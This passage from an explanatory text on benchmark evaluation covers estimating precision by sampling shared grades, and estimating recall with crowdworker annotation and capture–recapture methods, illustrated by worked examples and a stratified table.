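They tested this by simulation, treating the 2015 judgments as complete. Sampling removed the bias whether or not the systems shared grades. With about 150 grades per system, sharing them narrowed the median 90% interval for precision from 0.14 to 0.06. In another simulation, which added 40 systems one at a time, sharing let evaluators test up to ten times as many systems for the same cost. These savings depend on how much the systems' answers overlap, so a system with very different answers would still need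 nearly a full sample of its own.

In a trial on 15,000 news articles, grading 500 answers cost about $150 per system. The most cautious of the three systems had a precision of 75%, compared with 48% in the official competition. Part of the difference arises because the competition scored only relations about entities its organisers picked.

### Recall and the unknown total

A sample of a system's answers can't show how many correct answers the system missed. Chaganty and colleagues estimated recall by having crowdworkers read 100 random documents and record every relation, then checking what share of these each system had found. Each relation cost about $1.60 to collect this way, compared with $0.18 to check one that a system had reported. The highest recall among the three systems was 9.8%, but the same system's recall in the official competition was 27.0%.

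Even the 9.8% may be too high. In a comparison on ten documents, a majority vote of three crowdworkers found only about 78% of the names and other mentions that experts had marked. If the systems tended to miss the same ones as the crowdworkers, their true recall was below 9.8%.

Full reading is impossible when the answers are scattered over an entire literature. Capture–recapture estimates the total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Ecologists developed it to count animals, and statisticians also use it for people missing from official records, as in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which estimates deaths in Gaza. An ecologist marks some fish, releases them and later catches more. If a quarter of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably included about a quarter of all the fish. For a benchmark, the reference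 set is one list and the system's correct answers are the other:

estimated total = (reference entries × system's correct answers) / correct answers on both lists

In the two-system example at the start, the reference lists 80 of the 200 true answers. This method estimates the total number of true answers as 80 × 80/60 ≈ 107 using system A and 80 × 90/45 = 160 using system B. Both estimates are too low, and A's is little more than half the true total.

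The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an answer more likely to be on the other. The reference set contains 40% of all true answers, so under this assumption it would contain about 32 of A's 80 correct answers and 36 of B's 90. It contains 60 and 45, because curators and systems both tend to find well-known facts. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) describes the same problem in public health, where overlapping patient lists often lead to totals that are too low.

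Capture–recapture doesn't improve the estimate of recall either. Dividing A's 80 correct answers by the estimated total of 107 gives 75%, and dividing B's 90 by 160 gives 56%. These are the same recalls measured against the original reference set, because the formula uses those recalls to estimate the totals.

Splitting the facts into groups can help. *drpop* (2021), a software package for capture–recapture, needs two lists to be independent only among cases with the same recorded characteristics. For genes, one such characteristic could be the number of published papers. Suppose the 200 true answers consist of 100 well-known facts and 100 obscure ones, and system B's results divide as follows:

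| | Well-known facts | Obscure facts |
|---|---|---|
| In the reference set | 70 | 10 |
| Found by B | 60 | 30 |
| On both lists | 42 | 3 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 100 |

The two estimates add up to the correct total of 200. But the estimate for obscure facts depends on an overlap of only three. With an overlap of two it would be 150, and with four it would be 75. Facts may also differ within each group, and the estimates can't account for facts that had no chance of appearing on either list. Evaluators should therefore usually treat a capture–recapture total as a rough minimum.

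An evaluator can compare two systems' recall on the same task without knowing the total number of correct answers. True recall is the number of different correct answers a system gives divided by that total, which is the same for both systems. If system A gives 80 different correct answers and system B gives 90, B's recall is 1.125 times A's. The evaluator can estimate both counts by removing duplicates and then grading a random sample of each system's unmatched answers.
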